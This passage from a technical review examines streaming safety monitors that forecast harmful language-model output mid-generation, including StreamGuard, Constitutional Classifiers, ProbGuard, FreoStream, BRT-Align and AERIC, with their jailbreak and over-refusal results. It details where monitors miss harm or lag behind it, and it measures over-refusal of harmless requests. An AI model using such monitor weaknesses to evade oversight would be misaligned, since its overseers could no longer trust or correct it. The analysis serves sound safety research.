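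Another problem is that the judge, the response-level Qwen3Guard, belongs to the same family as the baseline, the streaming version. The judge is generally more accurate than the baseline, so StreamGuard may have improved on the baseline mainly by learning to imitate the judge. The results fit this explanation. On complete responses, the judge's largest leads over the baseline are on SafeRLHF (5.9 points of F1), XSTest (4.6) and Aegis 2.0 (3.5). StreamGuard's largest gains over the baseline are on the same three sets, in the same order (4.6, 2.4 and 1.9 points).

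Imitation can't explain the whole difference, since the Qwen Team also used its response-level guard to label the streaming guard's training data. StreamGuard may also benefit from starting with a different language model and from being trained on the training portions of several datasets whose test portions appear in the comparison. To measure how much forecasting contributes, Kavumba and colleagues would have to train the same model on the same responses with boundary labels.

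### Giving every prefix the final label

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, use a much cheaper target. They built a system at the AI company Anthropic to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One part of the system is a language model that scores the response at every token as it appears. In training, each prefix gets the label of the complete response, so a harmful response of 400 tokens supplies 400 prefixes labelled 1. The loss is:

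L = λ·L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over every position t

Here y is the label of the complete response, p_t is the classifier's score after t tokens, and BCE is the cross-entropy between them. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which Sharma and colleagues keep, with weight λ, to stabilise training.

The classifier worked better when p_t was the highest score so far instead of the current score. This matches how a service uses the monitor, because the service can't take back a decision to stop. It also increases the penalty for early mistakes, because a high score near the start of a harmless response adds to the loss at every later token.

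In automated tests, a model guarded by this classifier and a second classifier that reads the prompt refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Kavumba and colleagues' objection that such labels mark harmless openings as unsafe is correct about any single label. But a classifier trained on many responses sees the same opening with different labels. Suppose n training responses share a prefix and k of them are unsafe. If the classifier gives that prefix the score p, its total loss there is:

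−[k·log p + (n − k)·log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest where k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), which gives p = k/n. If 60 of 1,000 responses that share a prefix turn out unsafe, the best score for that prefix is 0.06. This is the conditional probability of an unsafe response given the prefix, the same kind of quantity that rollouts estimate.

Rollouts provide a less noisy target than final labels. A final label amounts to a single rollout, so when the true risk is 0.25, its standard error is 0.43, compared with 0.11 for the average of sixteen rollouts. The noise matters because the prefix includes the user's prompt, and even "The" may appear only once after a given prompt. The classifier then has to average over similar prefixes. A large model trained on too few examples may memorise the labels instead, and could then make the mistake that Kavumba and colleagues describe.

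However, final labels also make better use of computation. The 3,700 rollouts that StreamGuard's method needs for one long response could instead be 3,700 complete responses to different prompts, with every prefix labeled. That training data would be much more varied, and I expect it would be more useful than precise targets for a few hundred prefixes.

Kavumba and colleagues did not test this. They left Anthropic's system out of their comparison because it isn't public, and all their versions of StreamGuard learn from rollouts.

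The two targets can also reflect the behaviour of different models. Final labels depend on which responses are in the training set. If half of those responses are harmful, a neutral opening will score about 0.5, even if the model in service produces one harmful response in a thousand. Fresh rollouts avoid this distortion, although the choice of prompts still affects how often risky prefixes appear. Sharma and colleagues generated their training responses with a model that was not trained to be harmless, so their classifier's scores tend to reflect what that model would write next. An operator could remove much of this difference by collecting and labelling responses from the model in service.

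A later Anthropic system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses the objection. It uses a linear probe trained on the guarded model's hidden states, again with one label for each complete exchange. It averages the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens, so a single spike can't trigger an alarm. The training loss gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the verdict, so the probe can confidently score a prefix as harmless if only later text makes the exchange harmful. In the paper's tests, both changes were crucial to the probe's performance.

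This is consistent with the calculation above, which finds the best score for each prefix separately. A linear probe can't set each score independently, and training it to fit unpredictable openings may make it worse at recognising clear harm. The weighted loss avoids this problem by sacrificing some forecasting accuracy. The complete system, which combines the probe with a larger classifier, flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

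### ProbGuard and the first ten tokens

ProbGuard, the monitor by Huang and colleagues, predicts the same average as StreamGuard but takes its rollouts from the monitored model. For each early prefix, that model generates 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Harm that would begin after that limit doesn't count. The training prefixes are 5 to 15 tokens long and come from responses to 3,000 harmful prompts.

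ProbGuard uses token probabilities as well as the prompt. At each step it takes the 50 most probable tokens, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and averages the vectors, weighted by probability. If a model begins with "Sure" after giving "Sorry" a 40% probability, ProbGuard's input reflects that the model nearly refused, which the text alone does not show. The method works across different models without access to their hidden states.

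Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the target, so lower is better. ProbGuard scored 0.014 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.115 on ten-token prefixes that Qwen3-8B generated from prompts in the PKU dataset. The size of this gap is unsurprising because ProbGuard was trained on targets of this kind, while Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to recognise text that is already unsafe.

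When Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on the chosen tokens alone, it scored 0.016, almost as good as its score with the probabilities. The probabilities helped somewhat more on responses from Llama 3, where they reduced the score from 0.029 to 0.023. Most of ProbGuard's advantage therefore seems to come from its training target, which a monitor that reads only text can learn nearly as well. Reading twenty tokens of the response instead of five also helped little, improving the largest version's Brier score only from 0.0174 to 0.0157.

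They then tested whether the forecast could stop jailbreaks after ten tokens. They applied six kinds of attack to 200 harmful prompts and had GPT-5 judge the results. Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time on one half of the prompts and 38% on the other. With ProbGuard, the average success rate was 0.75%, compared with 2.42% for Llama Guard 3, the best of the other monitors. Every prompt was harmful, so a monitor that stopped every response would have scored 0%. The test therefore doesn't measure how often ProbGuard would interrupt ordinary conversations, which is a serious question because it was trained only on harmful prompts.

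The choice of judge matters here too. The page for Hugging Face's *CalibEval* describes ProbGuard's judge as a classifier built on RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model than those it judges. Its verdicts matched the PKU dataset's labels on 94.3% of responses, while GPT-5's matched on only 79.1%, largely because GPT-5 classified as unsafe 41.4% of the responses labelled safe. ProbGuard thus learned a less strict standard of harm than the jailbreak test applied. ProbGuard's model card on Hugging Face warns that results also depend on the monitored model, the decoding method, the prefix length and the threshold, and advises operators to validate it on their own kind of traffic.

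### Using a forecast to cancel alarms

A forecast can also prevent a false alarm. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a streaming guard that stops a response at the word "overdose" when the text is about preventing one. The system adds a verifier to Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the streaming guard flags a token, the verifier briefly summarizes how the response is likely to continue, reasons about the prefix and the predicted continuation together, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

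To train the verifier, Wang, Shen and colleagues cut responses at random points and had GPT-4o write the summary and reasoning for each prefix. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each summary with the text that actually followed, and discarded poor matches. They also discarded examples whose reasoning contradicted the known safety label. The verifier therefore learns to describe one probable continuation, whereas StreamGuard estimates the average harm of many.

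A separate change to training makes the streaming guard itself better at catching jailbreaks. The verifier's training examples contain some information about safety and much that concerns only prediction and reasoning. Wang, Shen and colleagues compute the update these examples would make to the guard's parameters and keep only the component in the direction of the update from ordinary safety labels.

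The tests used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as the monitored models. The over-refusal rate is the share of sensitive but harmless requests that are refused, and the attack success rate is the share of jailbreaks that get through.

| System | Over-refusal, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Over-refusal, DeepSeek-R1 | Attack success, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 28.37% | 17.18% | 19.38% | 8.60% |
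| FreoStream without the verifier | 28.71% | 12.03% | 20.87% | 6.46% |
| FreoStream | 7.20% | 12.51% | 9.37% | 6.35% |

The last two rows differ only in the verifier. With GPT-4o, the verifier removed about three quarters of the refusals and let through only half a percentage point more attacks. This is a cleaner comparison than StreamGuard's against Qwen3Guard-Stream because the underlying guard stays the same. It still doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting, since the verifier also reasons at length before it decides. A verifier that reasoned only about the existing text might cancel many of the same alarms.

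FreoStream can't warn earlier than its streaming guard, because it makes a forecast only after that guard raises an alarm. It may well stop the response later than the guard would alone. The verifier can write up to 1,024 tokens while the monitored model continues, so the service must either delay the new text or risk having to withdraw it.

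## Treating generation as a path that may enter an unsafe region

Engineers who design aircraft and robots have long had to predict failures. One of their methods, reachability analysis, determines whether a system that starts in a given state will enter a forbidden region at any point along its path, rather than averaging over possible futures. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that language models need this kind of lookahead, because a guardrail that assesses one token at a time may detect an unsafe outcome only once the model has committed to it. Karnik and Bansal applied the method to language models in BRT-Align, a monitor that reads hidden states and can also steer the model away from harm.

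### Reachable sets and reachable tubes

The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The state is a list of numbers describing the situation at one moment, such as each aircraft's position, speed and heading. The dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and the pilots' inputs into the next state. The failure set contains every state in which the aircraft are less than five miles apart.

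Two aircraft that are six miles apart and closing fast are not yet in the failure set, but they may no longer be able to avoid it. Reachability analysis works backwards from the failure set to find all such states. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the system will be in the failure set exactly at the end of a chosen period. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which it will be there at some point during the period. The tube is usually more useful for safety because it includes states that lead to a temporary failure, such as when two aircraft pass within a mile of each other and then separate before the period ends.

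Karnik and Bansal's margin ℓ and value function V come from this method. In engineering, ℓ is usually the distance to the edge of the failure set, with negative values inside the set, so V measures how close the path comes to failure. The tube is the set of states where V is zero or below.

The traditional way to compute V is to divide the space of states into a grid, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A hidden state in Llama2-7b has 4,096 dimensions, so even a grid with two values per dimension would have 2^4096 points, or about 10^1233. Karnik and Bansal therefore train a neural network to estimate V.

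### How BRT-Align learns the value function

In BRT-Align, the state z_t is the hidden state of the latest token at layer 20 of the model. The margin comes from the text:

ℓ(z_t) = 0.5 − c(text up to token t)

Here c is the offensive-language classifier's probability that the text is offensive, so the margin runs from 0.5 for clearly harmless text to −0.5 for clearly offensive text.

The lowest margin over the rest of the response is either the margin at token t or the lowest one after it, so V(z_t) = min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})). An equation of this type, which defines the value of a state through the value of the next one, is a Bellman recursion. It lets the network learn from pairs of neighbouring tokens. Karnik and Bansal use a discounted version:

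V(z_t) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z_t) + γ·min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})), with V(z_T) = ℓ(z_T) at the last token T.

They set the discount γ to 0.99. With γ = 1, an estimate that was too low at one token could pass back in full to every earlier token, because the minimum always keeps the lower number. A discount below 1 shrinks such errors as they pass back. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a robotics paper, traces the use of a discounted value function in large state spaces to work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019.

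Karnik and Bansal call this monitor RL-BRT-Align because it learns by reinforcement learning. They also train a simpler one, SAMPLE-BRT-Align, whose target at every token is the margin of the finished response, ℓ(z_T). The simpler monitor approximates the reachable set, since it considers only where the path ends. The two are easier to remember as the "tube version" and the "final-label version", respectively.

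The two targets can be compared on an invented response of five tokens that turns offensive at token 4 and recovers at token 5:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin ℓ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Target of the tube version | −0.088 | −0.093 | −0.097 | −0.100 | 0.100 |
| Target of the final-label version | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The recursion computes the tube targets backward from the last token. At token 5, V equals the margin, 0.1. At token 4, the lower of −0.1 and 0.1 is −0.1, so V is 0.01 × (−0.1) + 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.1. At token 3, V is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.097. Two more steps give a V of −0.088 at token 1.

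If both networks learned their targets perfectly and used an alarm threshold of zero, the tube version would raise an alarm at token 1, three tokens before the offensive text, and the final-label version would never raise one. Karnik and Bansal score both monitors against the margin of the finished response, which is 0.1 here, so the tube version's alarm counts as false. For a streaming service, though, the alarm looks correct, because a user would see the offensive text at token 4.

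This scoring differs from the convention in control theory. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in formal methods, the mathematical study of whether systems meet their specifications, a path violates safety once it enters an unsafe set, whatever happens afterwards. The paper applies this rule to language models. Under it, the correct answer for each response would be its lowest margin, and the tube version would be right about the example.

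The discount also limits how far ahead the tube version can warn. Suppose the margin stays at a until the text turns offensive k tokens later, with a margin of −m. The recursion then gives:

V = a·(1 − γ^k) − m·γ^k

If the classifier's confidence that the early text is harmless equals its confidence that the later text is offensive (a = m), V is negative only when the offensive text is at most 68 tokens away. For clearly harmless text (a = 0.4) that later becomes slightly offensive (m = 0.1), the limit is 22 tokens. Even a perfectly trained network would classify an earlier prefix as safe. An operator could extend the range by raising the alarm threshold above zero, but this would also cause more false alarms.

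### What "inevitable" and "worst case" mean here

Karnik and Bansal write that a harmful completion is "inevitable" once V is zero or below, and that V estimates the "worst-case evolution" of the response. Both terms have stricter meanings in control theory. In the aircraft example, one pilot tries to avoid a second aircraft, whose movements are treated as a disturbance and assumed to be the worst possible for the pilot. A state is in the tube if the disturbance can force a failure whatever the pilot does. Likewise, in *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, a negative V means that the robot will fail even under the safest possible policy.

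The value function V in BRT-Align includes no control input and no disturbance. Greedy decoding produces only one path, and V describes the worst moment on it. This is like checking whether two aircraft will come too close if both keep to their planned courses. "Inevitable" therefore means only that harm will follow if nobody intervenes.

Even that weaker claim requires an exact V, which the network cannot provide. Its only input is the latest token's hidden state at layer 20, while the language model also uses stored information about all the earlier tokens to choose the next one. Two prefixes can therefore have almost the same hidden state at layer 20 and still end differently, but the network has to give them almost the same score. Karnik and Bansal deliberately leave out the stored information because it grows with every token and would make the state too large to analyse.

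With greedy decoding and no discount, a monitor using an exact V would also raise its alarm before the first token of the response or not at all. Each new token leaves fewer tokens over which to take the minimum, so V can rise along a path but never fall. For every response that was going to become unsafe, V would therefore be zero or below from the prompt onwards. Any alarm that first appears partway through must come from the discount or from errors in the learned V. In practice the network probably behaves much like StreamGuard, with a forecast that becomes more certain as more evidence appears in the text.

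Most chat services sample their tokens, which makes a literal worst-case analysis useless. Pure sampling gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so nearly every prefix has a harmful continuation and would be in the tube. The operator needs to know how likely the harmful continuations are. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, studied models that gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. They added up the probabilities of the harmful answers among each model's likely continuations. The total was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models.

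That total is close to the future-risk score of the prompt, so the control-theory view is largely the same as the averaging view once sampling is allowed. The remaining difference is that, with a tube, a continuation counts as harmful if it is unsafe at any point, while StreamGuard's judge scores only the completed response.

### Tests on five models

Karnik and Bansal tested BRT-Align on Qwen2-1.5B, Llama2-7b, Ministral-8B, Falcon-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model responded to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm, and the offensive-language classifier supplied the margin at every token. The value function is a small network with two hidden layers of 16,384 and 64 units. Because offensive responses were rare for some models, Karnik and Bansal multiplied their weight in training by 16 for Falcon-7B, 32 for gpt-oss-20b and 2 for the other three models.

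They compared the two versions with two earlier methods that also treat generation as a dynamical system. One is SaP (short for Safety Polytope), which Chen, As and Krause (2025) introduced in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. The other is RE-Control, from Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*. The results for Llama2-7b were:

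| Monitor | Unsafe responses classified correctly | Safe responses classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, tube version | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, final-label version | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

SaP flagged almost everything and RE-Control almost nothing, so neither was usable as a monitor in this test. Comparing the two versions of BRT-Align is more informative because they share a network design and training data and differ mainly in their target. The tube version caught 2.5 percentage points more of the unsafe responses than the final-label version but wrongly flagged 8.9 points more of the safe ones. Its accuracy averaged over the two classes was 86.8%, compared with 90.0% for the final-label version. Its accuracy on safe responses also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points over five runs, compared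 with 0.9 for the final-label version.

Karnik and Bansal attribute the extra alarms to the minimum in the recursion, which carries the lowest margin in a response back to its beginning. Some of these alarms may be correct about the path, as in the five-token example, and count as false only because the test uses the label of the complete response. Others probably come from classifier mistakes, to which the tube target is more sensitive. The final label depends on one verdict about the complete response, whereas one wrong verdict on any fragment is enough to make the lowest margin negative. If the classifier wrongly called 1 in 500 fragments offensive, and its mistakes were independent, about 18% of harmless 100-token responses would contain at least one mistake. Mistakes on neighbouring fragments tend to occur together, so the real share would be lower.

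Scoring every response by both its lowest and its final margin would help separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the Llama2-7b results give little reason to prefer the tube version for accuracy. Its main advantage is that it tends to raise alarms earlier. Karnik and Bansal claim 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average, although that figure depends on the point they count from.

The offensive-language classifier also limits the results. One of the test sets, UltraSafety, consists of 3,000 jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions, yet the classifier rated between 96.0% and 99.6% of the five models' responses to them as safe. Many of the safe responses from gpt-oss-20b may be refusals, but refusals are a less likely explanation for the 99.2% rate of Falcon-7B, a base model without safety training. The classifier probably passed many harmful answers because they were politely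 worded, so these tests don't measure how well BRT-Align would forecast instructions for making a weapon.

### Why two steering methods made poor monitors

SaP and RE-Control were both designed mainly to change what a model writes. SaP represents safety as a polytope, a region with flat sides, in a space of learned features. A small network, the concept encoder, turns the hidden state h into a list of features f(h). Each flat side, or facet, is a linear constraint:

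φ_k · f(h) ≤ ξ_k, for every facet k

SaP learns the direction φ_k and the limit ξ_k for each constraint. A text is safe only if it satisfies every constraint. Chen and colleagues train SaP on complete texts labelled safe or unsafe, using the hidden state of the last token. Training pushes safe examples inside all the facets and each unsafe example outside at least one. Although the labels don't specify a kind of harm, some facets specialise. In one analysis, one facet responded most strongly to kidnapping and another to bullying.

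When a hidden state falls outside the polytope during generation, SaP searches for the smallest change that would bring it back inside, and the model continues from there. Chen and colleagues tested this against nine kinds of jailbreak. SaP reduced the average attack success rate from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B and from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. However, many of Ministral-8B's steered responses to the attacks were incoherent.

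SaP classified 91% of texts correctly on Llama2-7B in its own paper, but only 0.5% of safe responses in the BRT-Align test. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues trained it on the last token of a text, while a runtime monitor has to judge every token. Small error rates add up quickly when a single flagged token raises an alarm. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5.2% of tokens, independently of each other, would pass only 0.5% of harmless 100-token responses. The definition of harm also differed between the tests, and Karnik and Bansal kept SaP's default settings, which its developers had chosen for a different task.

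RE-Control works with a value function, as BRT-Align does, but its value is an average. Kong and colleagues treat the language model as a system with random transitions, because it samples its tokens. A reward model scores the finished response, and V(s_t) is the expected score given the state at token t:

V(s_t) = E[V(s_{t+1})] before the end, and V(s_T) = r, the score of the response, at the end.

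This is the same kind of quantity as StreamGuard's future-risk score, except that a high value is good. At run time, RE-Control adds a small vector u to the hidden state and adjusts u by gradient ascent, repeating the step u ← u + α·∇V(s_t + u) a limited number of times. Here ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest, and α is the step size. Kong and colleagues used the method to make Vicuna-7B more helpful and less harmful. With GPT-4 as the judge, the steered model's responses beat the dataset's reference responses 75.6% of the time, up from 57.6% without steering.

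Gradient steps depend only on the slope of V. If the learned V were too high by the same amount everywhere, RE-Control would steer the same way, but a monitor with its alarm threshold at zero could miss every unsafe response. The BRT-Align tests fit this explanation fairly well. On Llama2-7b, RE-Control flagged essentially none of the unsafe responses, yet when Karnik and Bansal used it for steering, it made 48% of them safe. This evidence is not conclusive, since almost any change to the hidden state will sometimes replace an offensive response with a harmless one. A control that moved the state in random directions would show how much of the 48% came from following the slope.

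Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier can be worse at steering. An ordinary neural network classified texts for Llama2-7B more accurately than SaP (97% against 91%), but SaP was better at preventing jailbreaks when they used both for steering. They conclude that classifiers with similar accuracy do not necessarily defend equally well. A later method, *Pref-CTRL* (2026), keeps RE-Control's network and gradient steps but adds a training term that pushes the values of preferred and rejected responses apart, which might also make the values more useful for detection.

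RE-Control may also have failed for a more mundane reason. Karnik and Bansal replaced its reward with their own margin, so under greedy decoding its target at every token was the margin of the finished response. The final-label version of BRT-Align has the same target and reads the same layer, but it caught 96% of the unsafe responses and RE-Control caught none, so the target can't explain the difference.

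The training might explain the difference. The final-label version is trained on the correct answer at every token. RE-Control is given the correct answer only at the last token. At every earlier token it learns to match its own prediction for the next one, so information about the ending has to travel back one token at a time. If that fails, the network is likely to predict a typical margin everywhere, which is positive because most responses are safe. The tube version has the same difficulty, but Karnik and Bansal start it from the trained parameters of the final-label version and gradually increase the weight of the earlier tokens. They do not describe starting RE-Control this way.

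A badly placed threshold can also produce near-perfect scores on one class and near-zero scores on the other, even when the monitor ranks responses well. A fairer comparison would first set each monitor's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. SaP and RE-Control might still do worse, but the margin would then reflect how well each monitor distinguishes safe from unsafe responses.

### Steering after an alarm

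BRT-Align can respond to an alarm by steering the model instead of stopping it. Its steering filter leaves the hidden state unchanged while V is above a threshold. Otherwise, it tries random changes up to a maximum size and applies the one with the highest V. Among Llama2-7b responses that were unsafe without steering, the tube version made 73% safe, compared with 48% for RE-Control and 19% for SaP. On the other four models, the tube version's success rate ranged from 54% to 85%. The classifier used to train V also judged these results, so they may overstate the improvement a human reader would notice.

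The steered responses also fit their prompts less well. Coherence, measured as the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response, was 0.52 for the tube version on those Llama2-7b prompts and about 0.60 for the other two methods. In one example, steering replaced a disturbing hypothetical with a question about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The filter can change the hidden state by more than the state's own size. For Qwen2-1.5B, the change could reach 100, while the largest hidden state at that layer had a size of 80. Most responses never trigger the filter, so average coherence over all Llama2-7b prompts fell only from 0.617 to 0.605, while the share of safe responses rose from 90.1% to 95.9%. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that coherence suffers, particularly for Ministral-8B, and suggest gentler filters. They also note that they tested only offensive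 language, and that use in medicine, law or education would require broader data, user studies and tests against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

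## Reading from hidden states that harm is about to begin

A monitor can also predict harm only a few tokens ahead. A language model computes each token from its hidden states, so these should contain more information about the next few words than about the end of the response. A short horizon also avoids training the monitor to flag a harmless opening when the harm is still 300 tokens away, as whole-response labels do. The warning comes at most a few tokens before the harm, but that is enough for an operator who only wants to stop a response before the user sees its first unsafe words.

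### How much a hidden state reveals about later tokens

The idea goes back to *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which studied the model GPT-J-6B. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New" and then "York". *Future Lens* tested whether the hidden state at "in" already contains information about "York". Its most successful method copied a hidden state into a separate run of the model, at the end of a short artificial prompt trained to bring out this information. The second run matched the original model's choice of the token after next in about 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a table of common word pairs. Hidden states from the middle of the model's 28 layers worked best.

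This would be harder for a monitor. The second run also received the correct token in between ("New" in the example) and used GPT-J's remaining layers to decode the copied state. A linear map from the hidden state alone, which is closer to a probe, was right only about 25% of the time. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and looked no more than four tokens ahead. The 48% average covers a wide range, from 95% where GPT-J was at least 90% confident about its next token to 26% where its confidence was below 30%. Lookahead therefore seems weakest where the response could still go several ways, which is where an operator most needs a forecast.

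Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why a model's hidden states contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features at one token that are useful only for later tokens. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help it predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. To test these explanations, they trained models without the part of the training signal that rewards a computation for helping at later positions. This made little difference to small models such as GPT-2, a result that favours breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important with scale, and they judged that it was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

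In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) examined individual features in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed each feature and measured how much the model's predictions changed for the next token and for later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from a hidden state. The maps relied less on features that mainly affected later tokens than on features that affected the next one. They conclude that lookahead comes from the similarity between the features needed at different positions, not from implicit planning.

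This evidence is a correlation in one fairly small model, and it doesn't show that models never prepare for later tokens. When Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories without pre-caching, the models predicted the text much worse (a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 with pre-caching). *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. Models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared further ahead.

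A probe can work even if the model doesn't plan ahead. If a response is about sleeping pills, features related to drugs and quantities help the model predict the next word, and they also make a dose more likely ten tokens later. But the same features would be active if the response were about to warn against an overdose. A probe that relies on them may detect a risky topic without predicting whether the response will be harmful, and a monitor that reads the text could detect many of the same clues.

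### AERIC's three heads

*AERIC* applies the short-horizon idea to implicit harm, such as advice that sounds supportive but encourages self-harm. The monitor reads the latest token's hidden state eight layers from the top of the model and compresses it to 128 numbers. Three linear classifiers, called heads, each compute a score from such numbers. Together they have only 387 trainable parameters.

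The hazard head, which does the forecasting, learns the narrow-window label. This label is 1 only when the onset is at most H = 16 tokens away. The onsets come from Li and colleagues' FineHarm dataset and fall near the start of the first harmful sentence. Sentences in the dataset's harmful responses average about 20 words, so the hazard head learns mostly from the second half of the sentence before the first harmful one.

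Because the label returns to 0 after the onset, the middle of a bomb recipe is labelled negative, just like harmless text. At most 17 positions in a response are positive, although harmful sentences appear throughout the harmful responses in FineHarm. It will be hard for a linear head to score the text just before an onset high and the text just after it low, especially if it relies on features that neighbouring tokens share.

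The other two heads partly make up for this. The support head learns to recognise safe, supportive or calming text, including harmless answers to harmful prompts. Its negative examples include text just before the onset and text after it. A high support score lowers the overall risk score, which should prevent alarms on responses that are emotionally intense but responsible.

The prompt-relative head measures how the response has moved away from its prompt. It takes the difference δ between the current hidden state and a summary of the prompt's hidden states. *AERIC* trains it on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, with the loss:

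L = max(0, 1 − r(δ_unsafe) + r(δ_safe))

Here r is the head's score. The loss is zero when the unsafe response scores at least 1 point higher than the safe one. If the unsafe response scores 0.4 and the safe one 0.1, the loss is 0.7. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the head can't reduce its loss just by recognising a dangerous request.

The combined score at token t is:

g_t = f_t − α·c_t + β·r_t

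where f_t is the hazard score, c_t the support score and r_t the prompt-relative score. The weights α and β come from a small set of candidates, chosen for their performance on development data.

Each head reads the hidden state of only one response token at a time. That state contains some information about earlier tokens, but *Speculative Probing* (2026) reports that in some scenarios, probes on the last token's state perform worse than classifiers that read the whole sequence.

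### How smoothing uses up the warning

Scores from a single token are noisy, so AERIC smooths them with an exponential moving average:

m_t = 0.3·g_t + 0.7·m_{t−1}

It raises an alarm when m_t reaches the threshold. Suppose the raw score g has been steady and suddenly jumps to a new level, where it stays. After n tokens at the new level, the average has covered a share 1 − 0.7^n of the jump:

| Tokens at the new level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
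|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the jump covered | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 83% | 88% | 92% |

The average takes seven tokens to cover 90% of a jump in the hazard head's raw score. If the alarm threshold is set at that level and the raw score jumps 16 tokens before the onset, the earliest the label allows, the alarm comes 10 tokens before the onset. If the raw score jumps only five tokens before the onset, smoothing delays the alarm until one token after it, even though the forecast was correct and early.

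An operator can reduce the delay by lowering the threshold. With the threshold at half the jump, the alarm goes off on the second token, but isolated spikes are more likely to cause false alarms. Giving the newest score more weight also reduces the delay. With a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the average rises by 90% of the jump within two tokens.

*AERIC* tested this change by raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7, which barely lowered AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is chance). AUROC fell from 0.714 to 0.710 on one test set and from 0.858 to 0.856 on the other. A faster average therefore seems worthwhile, although these figures don't show how many more harmless responses would cross the threshold at some point.

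### Results that do not measure anticipation

The test sets were DiaSafety, which contains conversations whose safety depends on context, and Harmful Advice, which contains subtly unsafe recommendations. *AERIC* used hidden states from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and compared the monitor with Qwen3Guard-Stream and the response-level guards WildGuard and ShieldGemma.

| Monitor | AUROC on DiaSafety | AUROC on Harmful Advice |
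|---|---|---|
| AERIC, Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| AERIC, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.490 | 0.371 |

AERIC has the highest scores, but its lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream is small. The 95% confidence intervals of AERIC's Qwen3-8B version and Qwen3Guard-Stream overlap on both sets (on DiaSafety, 0.684 to 0.743 against 0.651 to 0.713). WildGuard was at a disadvantage because it supplied only a yes-or-no verdict. AUROC measures how well a monitor's scores rank unsafe examples above safe ones, and a monitor with two possible scores produces many ties.

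These figures measure how well AERIC classifies complete responses, not how early it recognises danger. Each response's score is the moving average at its last token, and the last seven tokens contribute 92% of the weight in that average. A monitor that recognised harm only at the end of every response could therefore score just as well. The responses also come from the test sets, so the hidden states come from a model processing text it did not write. The test therefore can't show whether a model's hidden states reveal what it is about to write.

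*AERIC* also added the heads one at a time, using Qwen3-8B:

| Heads in use | AUROC on DiaSafety | AUROC on Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Hazard and support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three | 0.714 | 0.858 |

The hazard head alone performs about as well as Qwen3Guard-Stream on DiaSafety but much worse on Harmful Advice, so AERIC's lead depends on the two heads that don't forecast an onset. Most of the improvement on Harmful Advice comes from the support head, probably because much of the difficulty there is in recognising firm but responsible advice. The comparison doesn't test the other two heads without the hazard head, so it doesn't show how much the forecast contributes.

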